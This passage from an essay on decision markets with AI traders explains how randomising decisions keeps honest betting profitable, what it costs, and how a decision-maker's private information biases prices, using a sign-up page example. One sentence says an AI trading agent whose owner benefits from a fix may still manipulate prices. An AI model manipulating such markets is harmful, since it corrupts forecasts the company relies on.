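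The honest bet on A now has an expected profit of 0.05 × 20 × $13.1 = $13.1, the same as if A were certain to be used. The agent has nothing to gain from bets that push B's price down, and it would expect to lose money on them.

The lottery sometimes makes the company use the worse fix, which here lowers the overall chance of success only from 80% to 79.75%. If A had only a 10% chance of working, the overall chance would fall to 76.5%. If A might expose customers' passwords, even a 5% chance of using it could be unacceptable.

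Making the worse action less likely increases the sums at stake. The company can lose at most $69.3 in an ordinary market that opens at 0.50, but up to $1,386 if it uses a fix that had a 5% chance of being chosen, and up to $6,931 if the fix had a 1% chance. Traders must also be able to cover much larger losses. The proof assumes that traders care only about their trading profits, so an agent whose owner benefits from fix A may still manipulate the prices.

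### When the price doesn't measure the effect

Even honest traders can produce misleading prices, because the price of an outcome if an action is taken also reflects the circumstances in which a decision-maker would take that action. Suppose a company is considering a new sign-up page and opens two markets on whether it will meet its sales target, one for if it uses the new page and one for if it keeps the old one. The manager has seen sales figures that the traders haven't, and will use the new page if sales are strong and keep the old one if they are weak.

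| | Strong sales | Weak sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the target with the old page | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of meeting the target with the new page | 75% | 35% |

The new page lowers the chance of meeting the target by five points in either case. But the company will use it only when sales are strong, so the correct price is 0.75 for the new page and 0.40 for the old one. Someone who compared the two prices would conclude that the new page raises the chance by 35 points.

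Defenders of decision markets, including Hanson, reply that this bias arises only when the decision maker knows something that the traders don't. The company could publish the sales figures or let the manager trade on them. If everyone knew that sales were strong, the price would correctly be higher for the old page (0.80) than for the new one (0.75). Sharing information may be easier when the decision maker is an AI agent, because the operator can show the traders everything that the agent will read.

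Another reply is to use only the prices from immediately before the decision. Suppose one fix has a 60% chance of working, and another is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance. A test on Thursday will show which, and the company will choose between the fixes on Friday. The uncertain fix has a 50% chance of working overall, but on Monday it should trade at 0.90 because the company will use it only if the test goes well. By Friday the test result is known, so the price is no longer misleading.

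The company could also remove the bias by letting a lottery choose the sign-up page in a small share of cases, settling bets only in those cases and cancelling the rest. Strong sales would then have no influence on which page was chosen in the cases where bets were settled. With strong and weak sales equally likely, the prices would be 0.55 for the new page and 0.60 for the old one, which shows the true difference of five points. But most bets would be cancelled, so traders would have less reason to gather information.

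No trial of a decision market with AI traders seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Small, reversible software changes would be a sensible place to start, because a company makes many of them, sees the results quickly and loses little if a lottery sometimes picks the worse option. However, the company can often show both versions of such a change to random groups of users and measure the difference. A decision market would have to provide useful forecasts sooner or more cheaply than such a test.
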